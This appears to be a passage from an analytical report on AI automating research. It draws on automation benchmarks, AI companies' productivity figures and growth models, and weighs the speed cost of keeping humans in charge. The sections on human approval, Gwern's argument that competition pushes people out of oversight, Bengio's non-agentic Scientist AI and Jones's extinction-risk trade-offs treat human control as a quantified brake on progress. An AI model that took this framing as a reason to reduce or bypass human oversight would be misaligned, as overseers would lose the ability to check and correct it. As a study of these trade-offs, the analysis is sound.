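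Chen and colleagues also tested whether human direction helped. They started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. For this kind of problem, human guidance on methods was not a bottleneck.

However, people had already picked the failures and the benchmarks, and had written most of the literature that both groups of agents read. The choice of benchmarks mattered because methods that agents developed on only one benchmark did not work reliably elsewhere. Chen and colleagues propose that people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. In a task model, AI has replaced people in one task, but the project still depends on the other tasks.

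### Choosing what to study

If AI can search for methods but cannot tell which questions are worth pursuing, people would still choose the questions. In August 2026, *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested models' ability to make this choice, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. For each pair, a model had to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with them 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers.

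Someone who guessed on all 92 pairs would reach 60 per cent about one time in 25. Since Fable 5 was the best of several models, its lead over guessing may be partly luck. The gap between 60 and 77 per cent is much harder to explain by chance.

One explanation for this gap is that judging research is a separate skill that current training does not improve. Another is that TASTE measures whether a model shares the tastes of a particular group. TASTE treats the researchers' preferences as the correct answers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked better. If the researchers preferred the better proposal in only 60 per cent of pairs, a model with perfect judgement would score 60 per cent.

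To raise agreement among the researchers, Baig and colleagues had them discuss their disagreements before revising their scores, and kept only judgements the researchers felt strongly about. Both steps could make the answers more accurate, but discussion can also spread mistakes. Strong opinions are also more common in easy cases, so people might agree less often on the close decisions a laboratory has to make.

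The experiment with alignment researchers gives some reason to doubt expert judgement. On three of the seven failures, no human idea improved the benchmarks without harming the model's general abilities, although every contributor had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. This shows that experience is a poor substitute for running the experiment. The answers in TASTE may still be right, since proposing a method is harder than choosing between two, and the researchers could not revise their ideas.

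*TastyBench* asks models to predict how quickly papers will gather citations, instead of relying on expert opinion. Models did badly on this test too, but the paper cautions that citations may be a flawed measure of a project's value. Both imperfect tests suggest that AI's research judgement is weak, but neither compares the models' choices with the results of the research.

Even if the experts in TASTE are right, the harm from weaker judgement depends on how expensive experiments are. Suppose every pair contains one worthwhile proposal. A laboratory that follows the experts picks it 77 per cent of the time, and one that follows the best model picks it 60 per cent, so the second laboratory needs 28 per cent more projects to get the same number of good ones. If success takes five correct choices in a row, it needs about 3.5 times as many attempts.

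Poor judgement about which experiments to run wastes little when each one is a half-hour training run on a single chip, and 150 attempts can make up for a great deal of it. When the experiment is a training run that occupies a company's largest data centre, or a five-year clinical trial, the waste could cancel most of the benefit of cheap AI researchers. A modeller who applies Benjamin Jones's ceiling formula by looking only at the time people spend choosing projects will miss this waste, because a choice that takes an afternoon can determine whether a year of experiments is useful.

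## Observation of research as AI enters it

Experimenters choose the tasks in their tests, whereas a working laboratory chooses its own and also decides what to check, what to drop and what has become easy enough to try. Most of what outsiders know about how laboratories use AI comes from AI companies, which use their models to develop new ones and have begun to publish figures. These companies adopted AI early, their work suits it unusually well, and they have an interest in how the figures look.

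### An inventory of AI research tasks

Measuring an automation share requires a list of tasks. The standard American list, O\*NET, is too coarse for AI research. One of its tasks for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions that involve hardware and software, which covers nearly everything they do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists six groups of tasks: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The "run" group includes watching training runs for faults and keeping large computing clusters healthy.

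The inventory splits a task wherever its authors thought AI would automate the parts at very different times. It divides tasks that need research taste especially finely, because experts disagree about them. It rates how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. The last column of the table translates this scale into the terms of the growth models.

| Rating | What AI does | In a task model |
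|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Human task |
| 1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Human task, hardly changed |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person reviews everything | People more productive at a task they keep |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction | The same, or a split into automated and human tasks |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves | Automated task plus a human task of supervision |
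| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | Automated task |

Ratings of 2 and 3 mean that AI assists people, and only a 5 means that it fully replaces them. An average rating would hide this difference. If every task is rated 3, people still take part in all of them. If half the tasks are rated 5 and half are rated 1, the average is also 3, but AI has replaced people in half the tasks and the other half limit the pace of research.

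The ratings are the authors' judgements, which Epoch AI publishes as personal views rather than its own position. The authors point out that AI systems may not need to do every task on the list. For instance, people write memos to tell colleagues what they found, but AI systems might share results in another way.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and where computing power goes. Anthropic's own figure for the first measure is the 26 per cent mentioned earlier. According to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, the company says Claude "leads" this work, which is also Epoch AI's label for a rating of 4. If Anthropic and Epoch AI mean the same thing by the word, a person still supervises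 and approves that work.

Benjamin Jones's ceiling limits how much replacement on this scale could achieve. Suppose the 26 per cent refers to staff time, AI does that work perfectly and supervision takes no time. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, and ignoring the cost of computing, research could then go at most 1.8 times as fast. If supervision took a tenth of the time the work used to take, the maximum would be 1.7. For research to go four times as fast, people would also have to become more than twice as productive at everything they still do. Large reported gains at Anthropic must therefore come partly from AI assisting people with the work they still do.

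### Engineering before ideas

Two years before the inventory, Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers. All eight expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or interpreting results. They disagreed about how far it would go. Two expected AI agents to write code and carry out experiments from plain descriptions within five years, which could automate half or more of their current work. One considered a productivity gain of 20 to 50 per cent extremely optimistic.

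The order they predicted has held so far, and the pace has been closer to what the optimists expected. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

Owen's interviewees were unsure whether AI would manage performance engineering, which makes existing systems run faster or use less memory. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these speedups depend on how inefficient the original code is and do not carry over to real training runs.

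The evidence on judgement is more mixed. Anthropic identified 129 points where its researchers had taken a detour during an investigation, showed models the work up to each point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, shown how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the best model's suggestion as better in 51 per cent of cases in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

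But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been good, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20 per cent of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, the best model's suggestions would win about 42 per cent of the time. AI's choices are improving, but on this evidence they are not yet better than the researchers' own.

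Owen's interviewees said they spent relatively little time on high-level planning but considered it crucial to a project's productivity.

### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

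Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, found that the figure implies a researcher's total output has more than doubled under every standard economic model Kwa tried. This assumes that each line is as good and concise as before 2025. Kwa presents this as a personal opinion and says others at METR disagree.

In a simple version of the calculation, AI reduces the time coding takes until an engineer produces eight times as much code, and the engineer divides the working day between coding and other tasks to get the most research done. The ranges cover values of σ between 0.5 and 2.

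| Share of time spent on code before AI | Gain in research output if all the code is useful | Gain if half of it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6–1.7 times | 1.3–1.5 times |
| 50% | 2.7–2.9 times | 1.9–2.1 times |
| 75% | 4.8–5.0 times | 2.7–3.0 times |

The result depends heavily on how much of the job was coding and how much of the new code is useful, but hardly at all on σ. So the large increase in code provides almost no evidence about whether coding and the rest of research are substitutes or complements.

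The share of code that AI writes is also poor evidence that AI is replacing people. If output is eight times as high and Claude writes 80 per cent of it, the remaining fifth is 1.6 times as much as engineers used to merge. Software generates some of that fifth automatically, but the two figures alone are consistent with people writing as much code by hand as before.

Other observations point more clearly to replacement. One Anthropic employee reported writing no code for about five months. In May 2026, Claude finished 76 per cent of sessions on the most open-ended programming tasks without needing a correction, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude itself judged these sessions, and the mix of tasks may have changed, but this share is a closer measure of the work AI does alone than lines of code are.

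Some of the new code is work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The company had never thought the fixes worth four years of an engineer's time, so counting them as four years of research labour would exaggerate their value.

Meanwhile, human review of code has become a bottleneck. Anthropic reports that its engineers now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it, and that staff have far more ideas and prototypes than they can pursue. AI has begun to take over some of the reviewing. In a retrospective test, an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website. Until it catches most of the rest, faster coding will continue to add to human reviewers' work.

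### Why staff estimates run high

Employees' estimates of their own productivity gains from AI have risen quickly. In an August 2025 survey described in The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic put their productivity gain at 50 per cent. In March 2026, 130 research staff gave a median estimate of about four times the output they would have without AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower.

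One reason for doubt is self-report bias. Employees have to imagine doing the same work without AI, which some have not done for months. They can more easily recall the typing AI saved them than the time they spent checking, waiting and rewriting requests. In METR's early trial, programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

In an Anthropic survey of the heaviest users of its AI, the median estimate was a doubling and the mean, raised by a few very large answers, was more than a tripling. The sample was subject to selection bias because people who gain little from AI rarely become heavy users. The LessWrong poster wunan, who discusses the survey, did not believe the figures. METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall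 level of risk.

A survey of enthusiasts tends to overstate the average gain from AI, but selection can also make the gain look too small. A trial that asks people to give up AI tends to understate it because some refuse, as developers did in METR's repeat trial (METR, 2026). METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part.

An outside estimate is much lower than those from the surveys. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post written before Anthropic announced its Mythos model, estimates that AI speeds up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026.

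### From faster staff to faster research

Even an accurate estimate of staff output would not show how fast research is progressing. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

This is compatible with a fourfold gain for each employee, because research also needs compute. Suppose compute makes up two thirds of research costs, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, and the amount of compute does not change. Four times as much thinking then makes research 1.6 times as fast if σ between thinking and compute is 1, and 1.3 times as fast if it is 0.5. A limit on compute would explain the gap between the two reports, but so would exaggerated survey answers.

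In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR unusually wide access to examine whether the company's AI R&D was accelerating. According to AP (2026), the analysis found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders must therefore rely largely on METR's judgement.

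The comparison is also with the previous year, not with research without AI. The company bought far more chips in the meantime, which may account for some of the acceleration. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's bill for computing and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million for all of 2023.

Earlier data suggest that more chips do not fully explain the doubling. At OpenAI after ChatGPT's release, rapid growth in compute and staff only sustained the pace of software progress, because ideas were getting harder to find. If the same holds at Anthropic, doubling the pace requires more than growth in compute and staff, and AI's own contribution to research is the most obvious additional explanation. The evidence would be stronger if METR published how much of the doubling remains after accounting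 for chips and staff.

### Better algorithms and scarce compute

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), states that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic has also disclosed that it trained most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Yet Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

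These statements are consistent if researchers need compute mainly to discover algorithms and not for the final training run. At $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. That is less than 2 per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. Much of the rest goes to serving customers, but enough remains to run many experiments and AI researchers.

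The importance of algorithms therefore shows that research matters more than the size of the largest training run. Research uses both thinking and chips, so this does not show that thinking can replace chips. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks progress may speed up further as AI does more of the work on algorithms, even without much larger training runs. His forecast assumes that experiments will not become the limit, and the estimates from laboratory spending do not settle whether they will.

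OpenAI has published how well 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, predict text from its own codebase after the first stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) find that the prediction error has fallen seven times as fast since about February 2026 as it did between 2022 and 2025. The timing fits a growing contribution from AI systems to research, but larger training runs or better data could also explain the acceleration, so the trend alone does not identify the cause. A test on code may also exaggerate the improvement if developers have concentrated on code.

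### Science at large

One of the most widely cited studies of AI's effect on research outside AI companies is not usable as evidence. In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that an AI tool had greatly increased discoveries and patents at a large materials laboratory. MIT disowned the paper in May 2025 and said it had no confidence in the data or the findings. Any estimate that relies on the paper needs another source.

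The largest remaining study covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, used a language model to identify papers whose authors used AI methods. Scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who do not, receive nearly five times as many citations and become project leaders 1.4 years earlier. But AI use is associated with a 4.6 per cent narrower range of topics across science and 22 per cent less engagement between follow-up studies. Hao and colleagues attribute the narrowing to a shift towards topics that already have plenty of data.

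The threefold difference cannot be attributed to AI alone, because scientists with more money, larger teams or greater ambition are more likely to adopt new methods and would probably publish more anyway. The data also go back to 1980, so much of the AI in them consists of programs that classify images or fit patterns for a scientist who runs the project. The data are therefore evidence about AI as an assistant and give little indication of what happens when an AI system runs the project itself.

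This narrowing matters for growth models because AI can benefit each scientist without benefiting science as a whole. If more scientists work on the same data-rich questions, more of their results overlap, which lowers λ, the exponent in the idea production function that accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, for example, tripling research effort produces only 1.7 times the progress.

Paper counts have become an even less reliable measure of research progress as AI has made papers easier to write. Submissions to arXiv, where researchers post papers before publication, have grown strongly in recent years, but that growth measures only the volume of papers.

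In growth models, ideas are measured as proportional improvements in technology, so twice as many papers does not mean twice as many ideas. Additional papers also add work for the moderators, reviewers and readers who decide what is worth reading. If the number of papers doubles and these people have no more time than before, each paper gets half as much of their attention, and a good result becomes easier to miss.

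## What it costs to keep people in charge of research

In most of the models, the share of today's human research tasks that people keep (h) depends on what AI can do. But a laboratory or government may also keep people in research when AI could replace them, for example because it does not trust the AI or because the law requires a responsible person. It then gives up the extra progress that a competitor without such a rule would make in the same time.

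### Competitors with the same AI

The table compares competing laboratories that have equally good AI but let people keep different shares of their old tasks. Benjamin Jones's ceiling formula gives the most that research could speed up in each laboratory if AI were infinitely good, again with a third of today's spending going to machines. A lower elasticity of substitution between research tasks (σ) means stronger bottlenecks. The last column shows the speedup if AI instead becomes ten times as productive.

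| Human tasks that people keep | Ceiling, σ = 0.3 | Ceiling, σ = 0.5 | Ceiling, σ = 2/3 | Speed-up with AI 10 times better, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.8 | 9 | 27 | 4.1 |
| 20% | 18 | 56 | 422 | 9.6 |
| 10% | 48 | 225 | 3,375 | 14 |
| None | no limit | no limit | no limit | 22.5 |

Jones published the figure of 225. The others are illustrations calculated from the same equations.

With σ at 0.5, the laboratory that keeps 10 per cent of the tasks for people has a maximum research speed 25 times that of the one that keeps half. The gap is tenfold with σ at 0.3 and 125-fold with σ at 2/3. If AI is only ten times as productive as today's machines, however, the gap is 3.4-fold, so keeping tasks for people slows research more as AI improves.

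Keeping people on the last few tasks lowers the ceiling the most. With σ at 0.5, handing the first tenth of the human tasks to machines raises the ceiling by 23 per cent, while cutting the human share from 20 to 10 per cent quadruples it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, find the same pattern for the whole economy. If machines take over tasks at a steady pace and σ is below 1, most of the gain in output comes when they take over the final tasks.

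People can stay in charge without doing half the work, though. If they only chose the research questions and decided which results to use, and this took 5 per cent of today's staff time, the ceiling would be 900. But that calculation includes only hours of work, not the time everyone else spends waiting for a decision.

### Doing a task and approving it

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and people spend the last ten reviewing the result. If AI does the other 90 days of work ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, a 5.3-fold speedup. If AI does that work 100 times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days, a 9.2-fold speedup. Even if AI finished its part instantly, the review would take ten days, so the speedup can't exceed tenfold.

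For tasks that take a tenth of the budget, the ceiling formula gives a limit of 100 instead of ten (with σ at 0.5). The formula assumes that a laboratory can spend the money it saves on more reviewers. More reviewers help if the laboratory has many separate projects, but not if one person has to read the whole result before the next step can begin. Approval therefore slows research most where each project builds on the last.

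In the Anthropic study where AI agents looked for safer training methods, the agents tried about 150 methods for each type of failure, or one every 1.6 hours per agent. If a person had spent ten minutes approving each attempt, the search would have taken about 10 per cent longer, provided someone was always on duty. But at the study's rate of $150 an hour, those 25 hours of approval would have cost $3,750, compared with $960 for running the agents. If each attempt had taken a minute instead of 1.6 hours, the same ten-minute approvals would have made the search 11 times as long.

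A laboratory can reduce the delay by reviewing fewer projects. If people checked only one project in five in the 100-day example, review would average two days per project and the limit on the average speed-up would rise from tenfold to 50-fold, but the other four projects would go ahead unchecked.

### The pressure to remove people

The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push people out of processes they oversee. In this argument, a "tool AI" only supplies information, and people approve and carry out every action, while an "agent AI" acts by itself. If a person accounts for half the time a trading firm takes to make a decision, better software can at most double the firm's speed, but a rival that removes the person has no such limit. Gwern sees similar pressure in war, where the US Air Force has struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its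 drones and there are signs that human control is becoming a formality.

Gwern also doubts that human oversight stays useful. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people mainly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, more and more games were decided by the human partner's mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

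The ceiling model supports the economic part of this argument, but also suggests the pressure is weak at first. With σ at 0.5, a laboratory that removes the last 10 per cent of human tasks gains a factor of 1.6 if AI is ten times as productive as today's machines, and 3.8 if it is 100 times as productive. A company might give up a 1.6-fold gain to avoid lawsuits or a ruined reputation. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

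Gwern also argues that agents learn better than tools because they can choose their own data and test their own ideas. AlphaGo, for example, first learned to predict human Go moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. But in the ceiling model, better AI adds little where people keep many tasks, so a laboratory that has already decided to keep people on those tasks loses little by choosing a less capable tool.

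### AI that proposes experiments and leaves them to people

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues want to preserve the division of labour that Gwern expects to disappear. They propose a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own and takes no actions. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and another answers questions by estimating probabilities.

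In research, the system would compare rival theories, propose the experiments most likely to tell them apart, and screen out dangerous experiments. People would run or simulate the experiments and add the results to the data. Bengio and colleagues expect this to "dramatically accelerate scientific progress" without the main dangers of agents. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announces a mathematical safety case by Bengio's team for such a system.

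The proposal partly addresses Gwern's point about learning, since the system can look for informative experiments without acting as an agent. Choosing well also matters more in a laboratory than in Go, because an experiment can take months while a practice game takes almost no time.

Whether the Scientist AI would keep most of the benefit depends on the field. Suppose theory, experimental design and analysis take 60 per cent of researchers' time, and running experiments and making decisions take the rest. If the Scientist AI takes over the 60 per cent, h is 0.4 and, with σ at 0.5, the ceiling is 14. In a biology laboratory without capable robots, an agent would have to leave most of the same experiments to people, so its ceiling would be only a little higher. In software research, an agent could run the experiments itself. If people then kept only 5 per cent of their work, the ceiling would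 be 900, or 64 times the Scientist AI's. With these illustrative shares, the claim seems plausible for laboratory science and doubtful for AI research.

An ordinary program could remove much of the human work by running software experiments and returning the results to the Scientist AI. But Bengio and colleagues point out that feeding the system's own outputs and new observations back into its next query is a way to turn it into an agent. The human step is part of what makes their design safe, so automating it would make the system less safe.

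### When other limits matter more

Keeping people in research slows it only slightly if something else already limits its speed. In the earlier drug example, experiments that AI cannot speed up take 60 per cent of the budget, which limits the speed-up to a factor of 2.8. If people also keep tasks worth 5 per cent of the budget, the limit falls to 2.4, a loss of 15 per cent. In mathematics, where AI might be able to do all but 5 per cent of the work, measured by budget, keeping another 5 per cent for people lowers the limit from 400 to 100.

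A shortage of chips has a similar effect in AI research. If compute is the bottleneck, a competitor that removes people from its research can do far more thinking but makes little extra progress.

Keeping more tasks for people also lowers technology less than it slows research, because ideas get harder to find. In the earlier example, research causes all productivity growth in the American economy and firms use new ideas at once. If AI is ten times as productive as today's machines, technology after ten years is 56 per cent above its old path when people keep a tenth of their tasks, and 19 per cent above it when they keep half. Research is 3.4 times as fast in the first case as in the second, but technology is only 31 per cent higher.

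Human review can also save time by catching mistakes. If a review takes ten days and one project in 20 contains an error that would later waste 200 days, a reviewer who catches every such error saves as much time as the review takes. Errors that lead to a failed clinical trial could waste far more than 200 days. This benefit lasts only while people notice problems that AI misses. The tests of research judgement suggest that people still have an advantage in choosing projects, but Gwern's chess example shows how such an advantage can disappear.

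A country that keeps people in its laboratories can also use discoveries that others make. If a faster country's technology improves by 10 per cent a year and its discoveries reach everyone else after three years, its lead never exceeds 33 per cent, however slow research is elsewhere. Erdil and Besiroglu describe how England tried to protect its lead in the Industrial Revolution by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export machinery. People regularly smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints from the 1780s until the 1840s, when England gave up the bans.

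Discoveries may spread more slowly in AI than in other fields because AI companies guard their methods, and even a short lead could be decisive in war. The spread of discoveries also weakens the case for one country to hold back on its own, because dangerous discoveries spread too.

### Delays in a feedback loop

A fixed delay sets a laboratory back much more when each improvement speeds up the next. In the earlier example of self-improving software with r at 2, the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. If a laboratory spends five weeks reviewing each doubling before using it, it completes five doublings in 3.3 years. A competitor without reviews completes ten in that time, so its software is 32 times as efficient as the laboratory's. The competitor's tenth doubling takes only 16 days, and a five-week review would more than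 triple that time.

If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. The same reviews then delay the third doubling only slightly, from 7 years to 7.3. So whether a short review causes much delay depends on whether r is above 1 for software research, which existing estimates do not settle. The review would also cause less delay if people could do it during a training run that takes weeks anyway.

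Permanently reserving tasks for people has a larger effect than a delay, because if σ is below 1, reserving any fixed share of tasks eventually stops the acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu apply this to AI that developers deliberately make less independent. If people have to make the key decisions, the effect on growth is the same as if AI could not do those tasks.

They calculate that output could still rise a hundredfold if people kept 10 per cent of all tasks in the economy and σ were 0.5. But they think it quite plausible that people could prevent explosive growth, which they define as more than 30 per cent a year, by keeping 25 per cent of tasks if σ were about one third. By their formula, output could then rise at most eightfold. That would take about eight years at 30 per cent a year, so there could still be a short period of explosive growth if automation came quickly enough.

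### Regulation as a brake

Governments could require every competitor to keep people in research, which would remove the advantage a laboratory gains by not doing so. Erdil and Besiroglu list several ways to slow AI's effect on the economy. Governments could restrict large training runs, use intellectual property law to limit training data, or deliberately create a bottleneck by forbidding AI to work without human supervision in places such as hospitals and courts.

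Erdil and Besiroglu judge it "unlikely" that regulation will prevent explosive growth, because it would have to hold for decades across most of the world while governments had enormous economic and military reasons to break it. They expect regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has not stopped proliferation, more than the strict regulation of nuclear power. However, they caution against high confidence and put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

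Better algorithms make limits on training harder to enforce. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that restrictions on training runs above about 10^27 operations could be enforceable for some time. They cite an estimate that algorithms for computer vision double in efficiency every nine months. At that pace, a model that needs 10^27 operations today would need about 10^25 in five years. Such a limit would already leave most of Anthropic's 2026 models unrestricted, since they used less than a tenth of the computing it would allow.

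Their argument is stronger against a permanent worldwide ban than against rules for particular kinds of research. A government can easily check that people supervise a clinical trial, because the trial involves patients and doctors and a regulator already has to approve it. An experiment inside an AI company's data centre is much easier to hide. Rules for human approval are therefore hardest to enforce in AI research, where a delay could do the most harm, and easiest where they do the least.

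### How much growth is worth how much risk

The main reason to accept slower research is that autonomous AI might cause a catastrophe. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculates how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting in return for faster growth. In the simpler of two models, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it carries some risk of extinction. Society should continue as long as

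yearly growth > yearly risk × value of a year of life

In the United States, a year of life is worth around $250,000, or about 6 years of average consumption at around $40,000 a year. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they lose more by dying and gain less from further consumption.

How fast the value of life rises with consumption depends on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a risk aversion of 1 and a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent, the best choice is to use AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, society should stop immediately, because the risk multiplied by the initial value of life (2 × 6) exceeds the growth rate of 10 per cent. With a risk aversion of 2 and a yearly risk of 1 per cent, it should stop after four and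 a half years. Jones calls these yearly risks "completely made up".

The second model avoids the need for a yearly risk by calculating the largest one-time risk worth taking:

| Risk aversion | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption infinite at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

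In Jones's published results, with a risk aversion of 2 or more, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, because people who are already rich gain little from consuming more. Longer lives justify a much larger risk.

The simpler model can weigh the growth lost by keeping humans in control against the reduction in extinction risk. At today's incomes, lowering the yearly risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth giving up 6 points of growth. In the earlier example with AI ten times as productive, keeping half of the human tasks instead of a tenth reduces productivity growth by about 2.7 points a year over ten years. That loss is worthwhile if the extra human work lowers the yearly risk by at least 0.45 points. This threshold is an illustration, and nobody knows how much human control would lower the risk. If people approved every result without understanding it, the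 reduction could be close to zero.

Slower medical progress may be the larger loss. In Jones's second model, AI halves the yearly chance of dying from 1 to 0.5 per cent. Each year's delay in reaching that point exposes each person to an extra 0.5 per cent chance of death, which in the model is as bad as a 0.5 per cent risk of extinction. Jones notes that many people consider extinction worse. Keeping people in charge also slows research least in medicine. With the budget shares in the drug example, a programme that would take ten years without human control takes 11.7 years with it. The extra 1.7 years would be worthwhile if human control lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.9 percentage points in total.

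Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much spending the risk justifies. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that is roughly 5 per cent of GDP a year. In Jones's model, spending at least 1 per cent is justified in most scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight, and 15.8 per cent is justified in the baseline.

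The baseline figure of 15.8 per cent of GDP looks too high by the paper's own assumptions. Spending that much for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The simpler calculation is more reliable, but it gives the value of removing the whole risk, and human control might remove only part of it.

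Society could also keep people in charge temporarily. Jones points out that it may be best to delay using AI while safety research can still lower the risk. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, adds pauses to Jones's model. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, its author found that pausing is the best choice in some cases.
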